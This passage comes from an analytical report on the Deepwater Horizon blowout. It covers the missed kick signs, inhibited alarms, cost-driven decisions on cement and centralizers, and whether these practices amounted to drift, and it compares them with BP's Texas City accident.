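- Companies must test the final string of casing, and must test again before disconnecting the blowout preventer at any point.
- A federal district manager must approve the procedure and the criteria for success beforehand, along with any later change to them.
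- Two barriers must be in place before the test begins. BP had only the cement at the bottom.
- Before replacing heavy fluid with something too light to hold back the oil, a company must get approval for a step-by-step plan. The plan must cover how the crew will test the barriers and monitor what flows into and out of the well.
- If there is any sign of failure, including a buildup of pressure, the company must investigate the cause immediately. If it confirms a failure, it must fix the problem, notify the district manager and get approval for a retest.

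Under these rules, the first rise in pressure, just before 5 p.m., would have triggered an investigation, and BP would have had to define what counted as a pass before the crew started the test. But the company does the investigating itself and has to notify the district manager only if it confirms that the test failed. Kaluza and Vidrine did look for a cause of the 1,400 psi and thought they had found one. In 2012 the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended that a competent authority independently review such tests in near real time, but the regulation's section on the test does not require anyone outside the rig to agree that the well has passed.

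## Why did the rig crew miss the flowing well, and which alarms had been switched off?

For about 40 minutes before mud spewed onto the floor of the Deepwater Horizon, the crew's screens showed signs that the Macondo well was leaking. The crew had just accepted the pressure test, so they did not expect a leak, and other jobs on the rig hid most of the usual signs of one. The drill pipe pressure still indicated a leak, but the crew missed this at first and then misread it. The gas alarms and safety devices that people had silenced or bypassed mattered only after gas had reached the rig, when it was too late to keep the gas in the well.

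### The signs of a kick

When a crew pumps fluid through a sound well, as much comes out as goes in. A kick adds fluid from the rock, and the crew can detect the surplus by comparing volumes or flow rates. Returning mud flows into tanks called pits, and any volume beyond what the pumps sent down is called pit gain. To compare rates, the crew can work out the flow in reliably from the speed of the pumps, while a less accurate sensor in the return line measures the flow out. The simplest test for a kick is a flow check, in which the crew stops the pumps and looks at the return line. If the well is sound, the flow out should drop to zero within a few minutes.

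Drill pipe pressure is harder to interpret because it depends on the fluids inside and outside the pipe and on the speed of the pumps. On April 20 the crew was pumping seawater down the pipe to push heavier mud and spacer out of the riser. The pressure should have fallen steadily while the pumps ran at a constant rate and held still when they were off. If oil and gas were pushing mud up from the bottom of the well and around the pipe, the pressure would rise instead. Each foot of mud that took the place of seawater outside the pipe would add

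0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) ≈ 0.28 psi,

so about 360 feet of it would add 100 psi. The crew could also watch for more gas in the returning mud, although some gas is normal.

Three men were directly responsible for watching the well. Dewey Revette, the Transocean driller, sat in the drill shack, a cabin on the rig floor, probably with the assistant driller Stephen Curtis beside him. Joseph Keith, the mudlogger, sat in another cabin and monitored the data for Sperry Drilling, a Halliburton subsidiary. Only Sperry's data survived the sinking. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cautions that studying a complete record is very different from watching the data come in.

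### How other jobs hid the signs

The crew began pumping at 8:02 p.m. They drew seawater straight from the sea and sent the returning mud to the pits, so the pits would have filled up even if the well was sound. To find the pit gain, someone had to work out

pit gain = volume returned − (pump strokes × volume per stroke).

Suppose the pumps send 500 barrels down the well, in 4,000 strokes of 0.125 barrels each. If the volume in the pits rises by 540 barrels, the well seems to have produced 40. But if someone has emptied a 30-barrel tank into the pits, the true gain is 10. The crew needed corrections like this several times that evening, and the rig's software did not make them.

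| Time | Job | Effect on the signs | What the crew could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8:02 p.m. | Pumped seawater directly from the sea | The pits filled whether or not the well was leaking | Passed the seawater through the pits first |
| From about 8:20 | Used the cranes | The rig swayed, which disturbed the pit levels and the flow reading | Waited |
| 8:28 to 8:34, and again from 8:59 | Emptied the trip tanks, small tanks used to top up the well | Extra fluid passed the flow sensor | Subtracted it, or stopped pumping meanwhile |
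| From 8:34 | Sent some of the returning fluid to a trip tank | That fluid bypassed the flow sensor, so the reading was too low | Added it back |
| From 8:34 | Sent other returns to a reserve pit and emptied the sand traps into the main pits | The main pit reading no longer showed what the well was producing | Kept the main pits for returns |
| About 9:10 | Moved mud from the main pits into the pit that had been taking returns | The volumes needed for the comparison were mixed together | Measured first, or waited |
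| From about 9:10 | Sent returns overboard | They bypassed the pits, the gas sensors and Sperry's flow sensor | Sent them through the pits first |

The crew normally did these calculations, but Bartlit's team found no evidence that they did them on April 20. The transfer at about 9:10 suggests they did not, because they apparently poured mud into the pit without first checking how much the well had returned.

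Nobody told Keith about the change of pits at 8:34. He noticed the main pits slowly filling and called a mud engineer, who correctly told him the mud was coming from the sand traps. Earlier that day, the other mudlogger, Cathleenia Willis, had warned the assistant driller, Donald Clark, that pumping mud to a supply boat would make pit gain harder to monitor. Clark said he would deal with it but never got back to her. After the explosion, Keith said the overlapping jobs had worried him too, but he had not told anyone.

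### The pressure from 9:01 to 9:49 p.m.

The well began to flow at about 8:50, but the data show no clear sign of it before 9:00, when Keith was away on a ten-minute break that he had cleared with Curtis. At 8:59 the crew slowed the pumps, which should have reduced the flow out, but they also began emptying the trip tanks. The fluid from the tanks made the flow out rise instead, which may have hidden any extra flow from the well.

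At 9:01 the drill pipe pressure stopped falling and began to rise. By 9:08 it had gained about 100 psi, although the pump rate had not changed. The increase would have looked slight on the trend line but should have been easier to see in the numbers. When Keith returned, he checked the data for the time he had been away and saw nothing wrong.

The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 to check that the returning fluid was free of oily mud before they sent it into the sea. Fluid kept coming out for about a minute longer than usual on this rig. Keith looked at the video from the return line and saw no flow. He may have looked too briefly or taken the flow for the fluid that usually drains after the pumps stop, or the crew may already have redirected the fluid to the overboard line, which the camera did not cover. Nobody seems to have gone to look at the line itself. Between 9:08 and 9:14, with the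 pumps off, the pressure rose by another 250 psi. BP's supervisor, Don Vidrine, told the crew to resume pumping and went back to his office.

The returns were now going overboard. Transocean's own flow sensor was upstream of the overboard line and could still have shown the extra fluid, but the crew did not react. Either the sensor had failed or nobody was paying attention to it. Then, just after 9:17, the crew started a pump against a closed valve, and the pump's relief valve blew. Revette sent Clark and others to the pump room to repair it. Four of the 11 men who died were last seen there.

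Until 9:27 the pressure behaved roughly as expected. Then the crew opened the closed valve on the kill line, and the line's gauge rose to about 800 psi. Revette and the toolpusher, Jason Anderson, noticed the large difference between the kill line and drill pipe pressures and stopped the pumps at 9:30. Over the next five minutes the drill pipe pressure rose by about 550 psi. Revette had a floorhand, Caleb Holloway, open a valve to bleed it off, but the bleeding took longer than usual. When Holloway closed the valve, the pressure jumped by about 600 psi.

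The pressure had also come back after the crew bled it off during the negative pressure test, when the men blamed the "bladder effect." That explanation required the rubber ring to be closed, but it was now open, so the bladder effect could not explain the new reading. If the crew had done a flow check when they stopped the pumps at 9:30, they would have seen fluid leaving the well. Mud did not reach the rig floor for another 10 to 13 minutes, and oil and gas had not yet entered the riser, so closing the blowout preventer at 9:30 should have stopped the oil and gas.

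The men tried to work out what was causing the pressure. David Young, the chief mate, came by to ask about the next cement job and found them concerned but calm. Anderson told him they would need a little longer, then left for the pump room. Nobody called Keith, Vidrine or the senior Transocean staff for help.

Transocean's internal investigator later called the pressure "a confusing signal" that had taken months of work to explain. The crew only needed to recognize that fluid was moving while the pumps were off, though it may well have taken months to reconstruct exactly what was happening in the well. Transocean's criticism is stronger for the period before 9:14, when the changes were small and the men were busy. BP itself rotated and enlarged Sperry's chart in its presentations so that viewers could follow it.

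When mud shot up the derrick, the crew could have sent the flow from the riser overboard instead of to the small mud gas separator. The valves were apparently already set to send it to the separator, perhaps to avoid spilling oily mud into the sea, and nobody changed them. The crew was largely following Transocean's handbook for an ordinary kick, but the handbook also said to send large flows of gas overboard. Sending the flow overboard might have delayed the explosion at 9:49, though Bartlit's team could not say that it would have prevented the explosion.

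### The earlier warnings and the screens in Houston

The crew had recognized a kick six weeks earlier, on March 8, 2010, but only after fluid had been entering the Macondo well for about half an hour. They were drilling at the time, and Revette, Curtis, Clark and Keith were all involved. The crew saw the flow out increase, the pits slowly fill and the gas content rise, so they stopped the pumps, did a flow check and closed the well. The pipe got stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill around the blocked section.

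So these men knew what to do about a kick. But on April 20 their other jobs hid the signs that had helped them in March, leaving them with drill pipe pressure, which is harder to read. They also had less reason to expect trouble. A 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico found only one associated with abandoning a well. The test had apparently shown that the well was sealed, and crews tend to relax as a job ends. One rig worker described the mood as "we're through, this job is done."

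After the March kick, BP told its drilling staff in the Gulf to discuss any change in the signs, however subtle, and "be prepared to have some false alarms." John Guide in Houston told BP's well site leaders to "up their game" and asked Transocean and Sperry staff to monitor the well more closely. Guide later conceded that this extra attention lasted only until the negative pressure test.

An incident on another Transocean rig was a closer match. On December 23, 2009, a crew in the North Sea was replacing mud with seawater after a successful negative pressure test. The way they had arranged the work made pit gain hard to monitor, and they attributed signs of a kick to other activities. A valve that had passed its test then failed, and oil and gas reached the rig floor, though the crew narrowly avoided a full blowout. In its own account, Transocean said the successful test had "blinkered"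 the crew.

Transocean held two conference calls about the incident and sent an advisory to its North Sea staff. It also posted a shorter version on a document system available to its whole fleet, but did not alert the crews. Bartlit's team found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had heard of the incident. This warning would probably have been more useful than BP's warning after the March kick, because it concerned a crew that trusted a passed test while pumping out mud. Still, reading it might not have changed what Revette's crew did.

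BP could also have had someone in Houston watching the well data. Sperry's data reached BP's offices in real time, and BP had a room there with dedicated displays for the rig. BP's two partners in the well, Anadarko and MOEX, could see the data too. None of the three companies used it to look for kicks, and Transocean did not receive it on shore. An observer in Houston would have lost the pit, gas and flow readings once the returns went overboard, but could have seen the drill pipe pressure rising from 9:01 and phoned the rig.

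BP knew that its crews were missing warnings. On April 14, its drilling managers heard in a presentation that early signs of trouble were usually there, "albeit invisible in the mountain of data." BP planned a system to analyze data on shore and advise crews during drilling, but not during the work at the end of a well. The first trial was due in late 2010.

### The alarms that people had silenced or bypassed

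Transocean's and Sperry's displays could sound an alarm when a reading crossed a limit. Users had to choose the limits and keep adjusting them as the work changed, and they could switch the alarms off. Crews typically set no alarm for flow because the pumps started and stopped so often that it would have sounded constantly. These display alarms were the only ones that could have drawn attention to the kick while there was time to stop it.

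The better-known allegations concern the fire and gas detectors. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators on July 23, 2010, that he had found the alarm system "inhibited" about a year earlier. He said the rig's managers had not wanted false alarms to wake the crew at night (*Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). Williams said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

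Accounts differ on what "inhibited" meant. Williams said a problem would appear on the control panel but not set off the general alarm throughout the rig. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), citing his testimony, describes a standard practice of setting some detectors to register gas on the panel without sounding an alarm. The shipping press article *Critical Alarms*, from gCaptain, says the setting disabled only automatic responses and officers on the bridge would still hear the alarm.

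Transocean replied that it had tested the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms, that they all worked, that nobody had bypassed them, and that officers on the bridge monitored them. It also said that the general alarm was under manual control because frequent false alarms make people less safe. In 2011 it added that the US Coast Guard prohibited systems in which gas or smoke detectors set off the general alarm automatically (Dittrick, 2011, *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*). The Coast Guard also described a general alarm that someone had to sound by hand.

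An audit for BP in September 2009 casts some doubt on Transocean's assurances. The auditors found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The panel in the drill shack showed faults that disabled the detection system, and the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about them. Transocean cited an inspection a week before the disaster that found the system in good condition. Both findings could be correct, since Transocean had seven months to make repairs.

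Several gas alarms reached the bridge before the first explosion, so the inhibited setting did not keep the officers from learning about the gas. The rig's procedures called for the general alarm once two detectors had gone off, but the officers did not sound it then. Transocean says they did sound it by hand, and both accounts could be true if they did so after the explosion. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion (WBUR's *Worker* (2010)). That might have given people in the mud pump room and other enclosed areas a chance to get out, but according to the bridge officers, very little time passed between the first gas alarms and the explosion.

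Williams also described a bypass in the drill shack. The control panel for the blowout preventer was in an enclosure with higher air pressure inside to keep gas out. If the pressure dropped, for example because someone opened the panel's doors, a safety device would cut the panel's power so that gas could not reach a live circuit. The crew had bypassed this device to avoid needless shutdowns. When Williams reactivated it, a supervisor, Mark Hay, reportedly asked him why, saying that it had been off for five years and that Transocean's other rigs bypassed theirs too.

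The Los Angeles Times described the device as a valve that cut off natural gas, but the Coast Guard's version is more reliable because it cites the transcript. The claims about five years and the whole fleet rest on Williams's memory of what Hay told him. The bypass had nothing to do with the missed kick. It may have let gas reach a spark in the panel, but investigators could not determine what ignited the gas, and the rig had many other possible ignition sources. With the device active, however, a loss of pressure during a blowout could have cut power to the controls the crew needed to close the well.

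The rig's engines were another possible source of ignition. Gas detectors in their air intakes sounded an alarm on the bridge but did not stop the engines. The system was designed that way, and nobody had bypassed it. The engines powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well, and Transocean argued that an automatic shutdown could let the rig drift and damage its connection to the well, a danger the Coast Guard acknowledged. But the officer who received the gas alarms had no training or written procedure for deciding when to shut the engines down by hand, and she left them running. The Coast Guard concluded that shutting them down at once might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area.

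## Did saving time and money drive the decisions at Macondo?

By April 20, 2010, the Macondo well was at least 38 days behind schedule. BP had planned to spend $96 million on it and had already spent more than $142 million. The largest expense was the Deepwater Horizon, which cost BP about $533,000 a day, or $22,000 an hour. Most of the decisions that added risk in the final weeks also saved rig time. There is much less evidence that anyone at BP foresaw a blowout and accepted the danger to save money.

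### The decisions that added risk

In its Chief Counsel's report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed nine decisions that increased risk and may have saved time, and found a safer alternative to each.

| Decision | Safer alternative | Saved time? | How usual was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use six centralizers, which hold the casing in the middle of the hole | Wait for more of the preferred type | Yes | Fewer than BP's own plans called for |
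| Pump the cement without waiting for test results or changing the recipe | Wait, or redesign it | Yes | Technical guidance calls for stable cement |
| Skip the cement evaluation log | Run it | Yes | Usual at this stage |
| Make spacer from leftover material | Use ordinary spacer | Yes | No known precedent |
| Remove the mud from the riser before setting a cement plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | No standard procedure |
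| Set the plug about 3,000 feet below the seafloor, in seawater | Set it higher, or in mud | Unclear | About twice as deep as on two other BP wells |
| Add no other barriers | Add a mechanical plug or heavier mud | Yes | Some operators routinely set more plugs |
| Accept the odd pressure test | Investigate further | Yes | No standard procedure |
| Bypass the pits and do other jobs while replacing the mud | Do the jobs one at a time | Yes | A North Sea crew had made a similar mistake |

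BP's staff on shore made most of these decisions. Halliburton shared responsibility for the cement, and people on the rig made the last two decisions.

### Too few centralizers

Cement flows most easily through the widest gap. If the casing lies close to one side of the hole, cement can rise on the other side and leave a channel of mud that oil and gas can later follow. Centralizers reduce this danger.

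BP's September 2009 plan called for at least 16 centralizers, and its January 2010 plan for at least 11. On March 31 BP's Brian Morel asked the supplier, Weatherford, for seven to ten. Weatherford had six in stock and needed up to ten days to make more, which would have been soon enough, but BP settled for the six. On April 15 Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cementing engineer, ran a computer model that showed six were too few. Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, had 15 more flown to the rig.

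The new centralizers were a different type, with separate collars to hold them in place. John Guide in Houston objected that the collars could come loose and jam the casing on its way down. He also wrote that "it will take 10 hrs to install them," which comes to about $222,000 in rig time. Walz gave way. Nobody at BP asked Halliburton to model the job again with six centralizers. One BP engineer wrote to another, "who cares, it's done, end of story," and added that they would probably get a good cement job.

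Gagliano reran the model anyway on April 18. It predicted channels and a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow, but he had assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers and used the wrong figure for the pressure in the rock. BP maintains that the missing centralizers probably made no difference, while Halliburton blames them for the failure. Bartlit's team concluded only that using six centralizers had increased the risk. It accepted neither company's claim and noted that Halliburton had never produced a corrected model.

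### Less mud, less cement and a slower pump

The engineers worried most that the rock would crack again, as it had on April 9, and that the cement would flow into the cracks. So they reduced everything that would put pressure on the rock.

Before cementing, a crew pumps mud around the well to clean it. Bringing the mud at the bottom all the way up to the rig would have taken 2,760 barrels, but the crew pumped about 350. At 4 barrels a minute, the difference is

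(2,760 − 350) ÷ 4 ≈ 600 minutes,

or ten hours. This choice saved as much time as leaving out the extra centralizers, yet it is not among the nine decisions. BP's plans show a real engineering reason for it, and other companies often skipped full circulation in deep water because it takes so long. Halliburton recommended it all the same.

BP also limited the cement to about 60 barrels. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that this was meant to reach 500 feet above the highest oil or gas, the legal minimum, although BP's internal guidelines called for 1,000 feet. With so little cement, slight contamination or a small placement error mattered more.

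The engineers seem to have missed that slower pumping could leave open two valves near the bottom of the casing, which were supposed to stop cement from flowing back up. A tube held the valves open, and mud had to flow through it at about 6 barrels a minute to push it out and let them close. BP's April 15 plan called for at least 8 barrels a minute to close the valves and only 3 to protect the rock. The crew never sustained more than 4.3 barrels a minute.

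At first no mud would flow. On the ninth attempt, at 3,142 psi, something gave way, and BP's team assumed that the valves had closed. Keeping the mud moving then took less pressure than predicted, which the team blamed on a faulty gauge. BP later argued that the prediction had been wrong and that a brief surge could have closed the valves. Bartlit's team replied that this would have been luck. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council concluded that the valves probably failed to seal. Weatherford could easily have supplied valves that closed at a lower flow.

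### Cement that failed its tests

Halliburton made the cement lighter by filling it with tiny nitrogen bubbles. If the bubbles merge or escape before the cement sets, it can harden with gaps that let oil and gas through. To check, a laboratory lets a sample set and compares the density at the top and bottom. Both should match the target, which was 14.5 pounds per gallon at Macondo.

| Test begun about | Density at top | Density at bottom | When BP got the result |
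|---|---|---|---|
| February 13 | 16.8 | 17.6 | Apparently not before the blowout |
| February 17 | 15.9 | 15.9 | March 8 |
| April 13 | 15.7 | 15.1 | Apparently not before the blowout |
| April 18 | 15.0 | 15.0 | April 26 |

The first three tests failed. The fourth was borderline, and the laboratory had first conditioned that sample for three hours, which experts thought made a good result more likely. Halliburton says the test was finished before the cement job began but has not said that any engineer looked at the result. After the blowout, Chevron's laboratory tested the same recipe for Bartlit's team and could not produce a stable foam.

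BP had the second result for six weeks, and apparently nobody there noticed that the test had failed. A BP representative later said, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests." BP's engineers knew that Gagliano tended to run tests late, and they had asked Halliburton to replace him, but they let the job go ahead without the April results. Shell often used foamed cement for this kind of casing in the Gulf, but BP had little experience with it.

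### The log BP did not run

A cement evaluation log uses sound to check the cement around the casing, because the casing rings differently where the cement is poor. BP had a team from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, on the rig and ready to run one. The log would have cost about $128,000, plus eight hours of rig time worth another $178,000.

BP's engineers had drawn up a decision tree that depended mainly on whether cement leaked into the rock. As much fluid came back as the crew pumped in, so BP sent the Schlumberger team home on the morning of April 20. The matching volumes showed that the rock had held, but they gave little or no information about channels, contamination or escaping nitrogen in the cement.

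Most operators would have waited to run the cement evaluation log until another rig came to complete the well. Bartlit's team thought BP should have run it at Macondo, because the cement job was difficult and so much depended on it. But the log might have missed the fault. It could not have covered the cement inside the bottom of the casing, where the oil probably came through, or the lowest part of the cement outside the casing.

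### How a $2 million saving changed the plan for leaving

The largest saving came from having the Deepwater Horizon install the lockdown sleeve, a device that keeps the top of the casing from lifting once a well is producing. Another rig normally installs it later. In late December 2009, a BP manager pointed out that the Deepwater Horizon could do the job in a day and a half instead of seven days, saving more than $2 million. Installing the sleeve early was not dangerous in itself and can make a well safer.

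The trouble came from the decisions that followed. The engineers chose to install the sleeve last so that other work would not damage it. Installing it would take 100,000 pounds of force, which they planned to get from the weight of about 3,000 feet of pipe hung below it. To leave room for the pipe, they had to put the cement plug, the well's second barrier, 3,300 feet below the seafloor. They also wanted to set the plug in seawater, so the crew had to remove the mud first.

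BP could have changed any of these steps. On two other wells it had used heavier pipe, which can be shorter, and set the plug only 1,500 to 1,600 feet down. The heavier pipe was on the rig by April 17, but the lighter pipe was already stacked and ready to use. Other companies commonly installed the sleeve while the mud was still in place. BP had also paid $42,902 to keep mechanical plugs on standby, then decided not to use one. Morel told one colleague that a cement plug cost nothing to leave in the well, and told others that a mechanical plug was risky to leave there.

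*Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* (Moritis, 2011) reports that the commission was most troubled by the crew removing mud from the riser before the plug was in place. Many people in the industry had never seen a plan put so much strain on the cement at the bottom of a well.

### Four plans in nine days

BP had known since at least January that the Deepwater Horizon would do the temporary abandonment, but its engineers did not seriously begin planning it until April 12. That day, a supervisor on the rig wrote that he and his colleagues were "in the dark."

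| Version | Negative pressure test | Cement plug | Lockdown sleeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 | None | 933 feet below the seafloor, in seawater | Before the plug |
| April 14 | After setting the plug | 3,300 feet, in mud | Last |
| April 15 | Before replacing the mud | 3,300 feet, in seawater | Last |
| April 20 | Partway through replacing the mud | 3,300 feet, in seawater | Last |

The April 14 version would have tested the new plug instead of the cement at the bottom. The next version fixed that, but Morel then realized that its test would lower the pressure less than the abandonment would. The team considered doing two tests, though Guide denies that this was the plan. On the morning of April 20 he settled on one. Kaluza later told BP's investigators that he did not know why there was only one, and suggested "maybe trying to save time."

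The crew first saw the final version at 11 a.m. that day. The Minerals Management Service had approved the deep plug four days earlier, in under 90 minutes, but BP did not tell the agency that the timing of the test had changed. BP had asked for approval of a similar change on another well in 2006.

### Why no review caught the changes

BP had outside experts review a well only before drilling started. After that, the main check was the management of change (MOC) review, which BP applied offshore to departures from the approved well plan but not to procedures such as temporary abandonment. The January plan contained no abandonment procedure, so Morel could rewrite his procedure without triggering a review. At Texas City, the MOC policy did cover startup procedures, but managers failed to enforce it.

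After the Deepwater Horizon arrived, BP used the process for only three decisions: the size of one casing, the type of the final casing, and stopping the well short of its planned depth. BP never used it for the centralizers, the cement recipe or the abandonment plan. It should also have used the process when Kaluza came from another rig as a temporary replacement, but did not.

The engineers reviewed changes by email instead. On April 15 Morel relayed a suggestion to replace the mud with seawater before setting the deep plug, and asked, "Does anyone have issues with this?" His colleague Mark Hafle answered, "Seems ok to me." According to Guide, the team never discussed the risk of setting the plug so deep.

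On April 17 Guide warned his manager, David Sims, that the supervisors on the rig felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants." Sims replied that they had to accept some last-minute changes, and that he was about to leave for dance practice but would talk that afternoon. BP could have stopped work for a day to catch up on planning. An internal review in 2008 had found BP's risk assessment in the Gulf inadequate, but the company had not put its improved procedures in place at Macondo.

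### The overdue blowout preventer

Federal rules required companies to take a blowout preventer apart and inspect it every three to five years. Major parts of the one on the Deepwater Horizon had last been certified in 2000. BP's auditors pointed this out in September 2009 and recommended finishing part of the work by the end of the year, but it was still undone in April 2010. Government inspectors who visited the rig on April 1 missed the problem.

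A full inspection can take 90 days or more, usually in dock, and the rig had not been in dock since it was built in 2001. At the daily rate, 90 days came to about $48 million. BP's contract limited what it had to pay during some repairs, so Transocean might have borne much of that loss. Guide said the rig had stayed out of dock because Transocean insisted on being paid during repairs. A Transocean manager said the company would have made any necessary repair whatever the cost.

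Transocean repaired blowout preventers according to their condition instead of on a fixed schedule, and explained that it considered this better than the manufacturer's method. It did this on all its rigs in the Gulf, so the practice was not a response to Macondo's delays. Bartlit's team rejected the claim that the method was better, since some kinds of wear can be seen only by taking the equipment apart. Transocean's records also suggest that it sometimes left batteries in the emergency controls for more than two years, although both it and the manufacturer recommended inspecting them every year.

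This maintenance probably mattered more for the oil spill than for the deaths. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council concluded that even if the emergency systems had cut the pipe and sealed the well, they probably would not have prevented the first explosions, because gas was already in the riser. But the systems might have saved the rig and greatly reduced the spill.

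### Did anyone knowingly trade safety for money?

The strongest support for the claim that saving time and money drove the decisions at Macondo comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). The court held that the spill resulted from gross negligence and willful misconduct by BP's exploration subsidiary, according to its later summary (2015). Judge Carl Barbier assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, according to AFP (2014).

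The law firm Lewis Brisbois' summary, *BP Bears Brunt of Liability for Macondo Spill and Accompanying Statutory Liability*, describes two separate grounds for the court's ruling against BP. The first was that two BP employees had acted recklessly in handling the negative pressure test. The second was a series of eight negligent acts that together showed "a conscious disregard of known risks." The court called three of the eight profit-driven. According to JD Supra, it also thought BP's conduct warranted punitive damages, but precedent in its circuit ruled them out. The court refused BP's request to amend the findings or hold a new trial.

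The court found a profit motive in fewer than half of the eight acts, and people can ignore a known risk for reasons other than money. The commission was more cautious, calling it a reasonable inference that the delays and extra costs had affected decisions, whether or not people were conscious of it. Nearly all the BP staff it asked denied feeling extra pressure, though they had reason to deny it.

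The emails suggest that BP's engineers underestimated the danger. They thought the worst result of using six centralizers would be having to pump in more cement later, and one wrote that he preferred this to getting the casing stuck. Morel told Gagliano that he would accept some added risk of trouble with the nitrogen, but his reason was to keep the cement from thickening too soon. Cost was not BP's only concern. It flew in 15 centralizers, and it turned down a way to install the lockdown sleeve that would have saved $120,000, because that method was more likely to damage the sleeve.

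### How BP's system favored the faster choice

It is easier to show that BP rewarded speed. Every day its staff compared the time each task took with the fastest times on record. The list of risks for Macondo covered effects on cost and schedule but not on safety. Senior drilling staff could earn bonuses of more than $100,000, based partly on reviews that tracked drilling speed and spending. Guide's 2009 review praised him for championing an "every dollar counts culture."

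BP's investigators conceded that a formal risk assessment might have led the team to run the cement log or take other precautions. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found "a lack of safety-driven decision making" in the days before the blowout. Both findings could be true even if no one chose money over safety. An extra plug would have delayed the team the same day, but the team would have seen its benefit only if the cement failed.

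Other drilling companies competed on speed too, and BP told its staff to stop work if they had safety concerns. But BP measured safety mostly by injuries, as it had at Texas City. In 2009 Guide's supervisor told him to bring his safety performance up to the level of his drilling performance. The main measure of safety in that year's review was the number of recordable injuries.

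## Which of these practices were drift, and which were something else?

Three questions help separate drift from other kinds of failure. Did a standard exist, such as a written procedure, a company rule or a federal regulation? Did people repeatedly depart from it before the accident? Had those who could have objected come to treat the departure as normal? The last question is the hardest to answer, and the best evidence for it dates from before the accident, because people did not yet have a disaster to explain.

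| Practice | Was there a standard? | Repeated departures? | Accepted as normal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfilling the tower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift by operators |
| Keeping the outlet shut for three hours | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | Misunderstanding |
| Signing for checks nobody had done | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift |
| Keeping the blowdown drum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift by managers |
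| Putting trailers near the unit | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reviewers misread the rule | Partly drift |
| Working 29 or more days in a row | No | Does not apply | Yes | Missing rule |
| Leaving the blowout preventer uninspected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift by Transocean |
| Accepting the pressure test | No | Unknown | Claimed but unproven | Misread warning |
| Rewriting the abandonment plan | No | Does not apply | No | Improvisation |
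| Sending returning mud past the pits | A duty to watch the flow | Probably | Disputed | Possible drift |
| Inhibiting the general alarm | Disputed | Only by Williams's account | Only by Williams's account | Unproven |

A practice can matter a great deal without being drift. Keeping the outlet shut left far more liquid in the tower than the habit of overfilling did, but it seems to have come from one muddled instruction.

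### Habits that pass all three tests

Overfilling is the clearest case of drift. Operators went above the transmitter's range in 14 of the 18 startups before the day of the accident, and nobody investigated. According to a 2001 American Petroleum Institute guide quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, once managers tolerate a mismatch between procedure and practice, "individual workers have to use their own judgment," and eventually somebody goes too far.

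It is less clear that the overfilling developed gradually. Operators kept the level high in nearly every startup from April 2000, when the startup records begin, so the records don't show how the habit began. Starting the tower in the same way was nevertheless much riskier in 2005 than in 2001, because conditions around it had changed. In early 2003, BP lowered the settings of the tower's relief valves enough for a pressure of 45 psi to open them. By then the trays inside the blowdown drum had collapsed, and in November 2004 contractors moved into the trailer beside the unit.

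Managers, rather than operators, departed from the standard on the blowdown drum by passing up three occasions when Amoco's rule called for converting it. Their decisions are documented in budgets, plans and emails, whereas the evidence of the operators' habit comes from the control system. The managers had time to think, and several of them knew what a flare would cost.

Transocean departed even more openly from the federal inspection schedule for blowout preventers. It knew about the schedule and had an argument for not following it, whereas the operators at Texas City didn't know what too much liquid could do.

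### Planned work and actual work at Macondo

In its Macondo investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board drew partly on the human-error researcher Sidney Dekker to compare "work-as-imagined," what designers and managers expect to happen, with "work-as-done," what the crew does. Some gap between the two is unavoidable because no drilling program can cover every circumstance, but detailed work plans and written procedures for critical tasks can narrow it.

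BP mostly left the negative pressure test to the crew. Its drilling standards did not cover the test. BP later described its instructions as "broad, operational guidelines" and said it had expected the crew to test the well as they had tested earlier ones. When BP's April 16 plan for the rig left the test out, Jimmy Harrell told BP's supervisor that doing one was "my policy." The board could not say whether another manager would have had the same policy. This resembles Snook's account of the helicopters and fighters, in which each group relied on the other to follow a rule, except that neither company at Macondo had written the rule.

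Transocean's policies on preparing for such work required written procedures for safety-critical tasks and written instructions to the driller at the start of each shift, covering the hazards of the next 12 hours. The board found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon used these instructions as the company intended. The rig had general planning sheets for the pressure test and for replacing mud with seawater, but they dealt mostly with injuries and small spills and did not mention a blowout. If the crew had worked this way for years, that would be drift from Transocean's policy, but there is too little evidence to establish how long they had done so.

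The abandonment plan was improvised, with four versions in nine days. BP put its well designs through five stages of formal review, but for exploration wells it postponed planning the end of the job until it knew what it had found. The abandonment plan therefore missed the five-stage review, as such plans normally did at BP. Engineers could send out changes as "Ops Notes," which might be short emails and needed no formal approval. This routine lack of review was a serious gap in BP's rules.

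The closest match at Macondo to Vaughan's paper trail is a July 2009 request by the well's engineers for an exemption from BP's standard for kick tolerance. Kick tolerance is the largest kick that a crew can safely pump out of a well without cracking the rock, and the engineers considered the usual tolerance impractical in such deep water. BP conceded in its well control manual that strict compliance would make some deepwater wells impossible to drill, which suggests that this recorded departure from a standard was not unusual. But the departure concerned how to handle a kick after detecting it, and on April 20 the crew detected the kick too late.

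### How a warning can become normal in one evening

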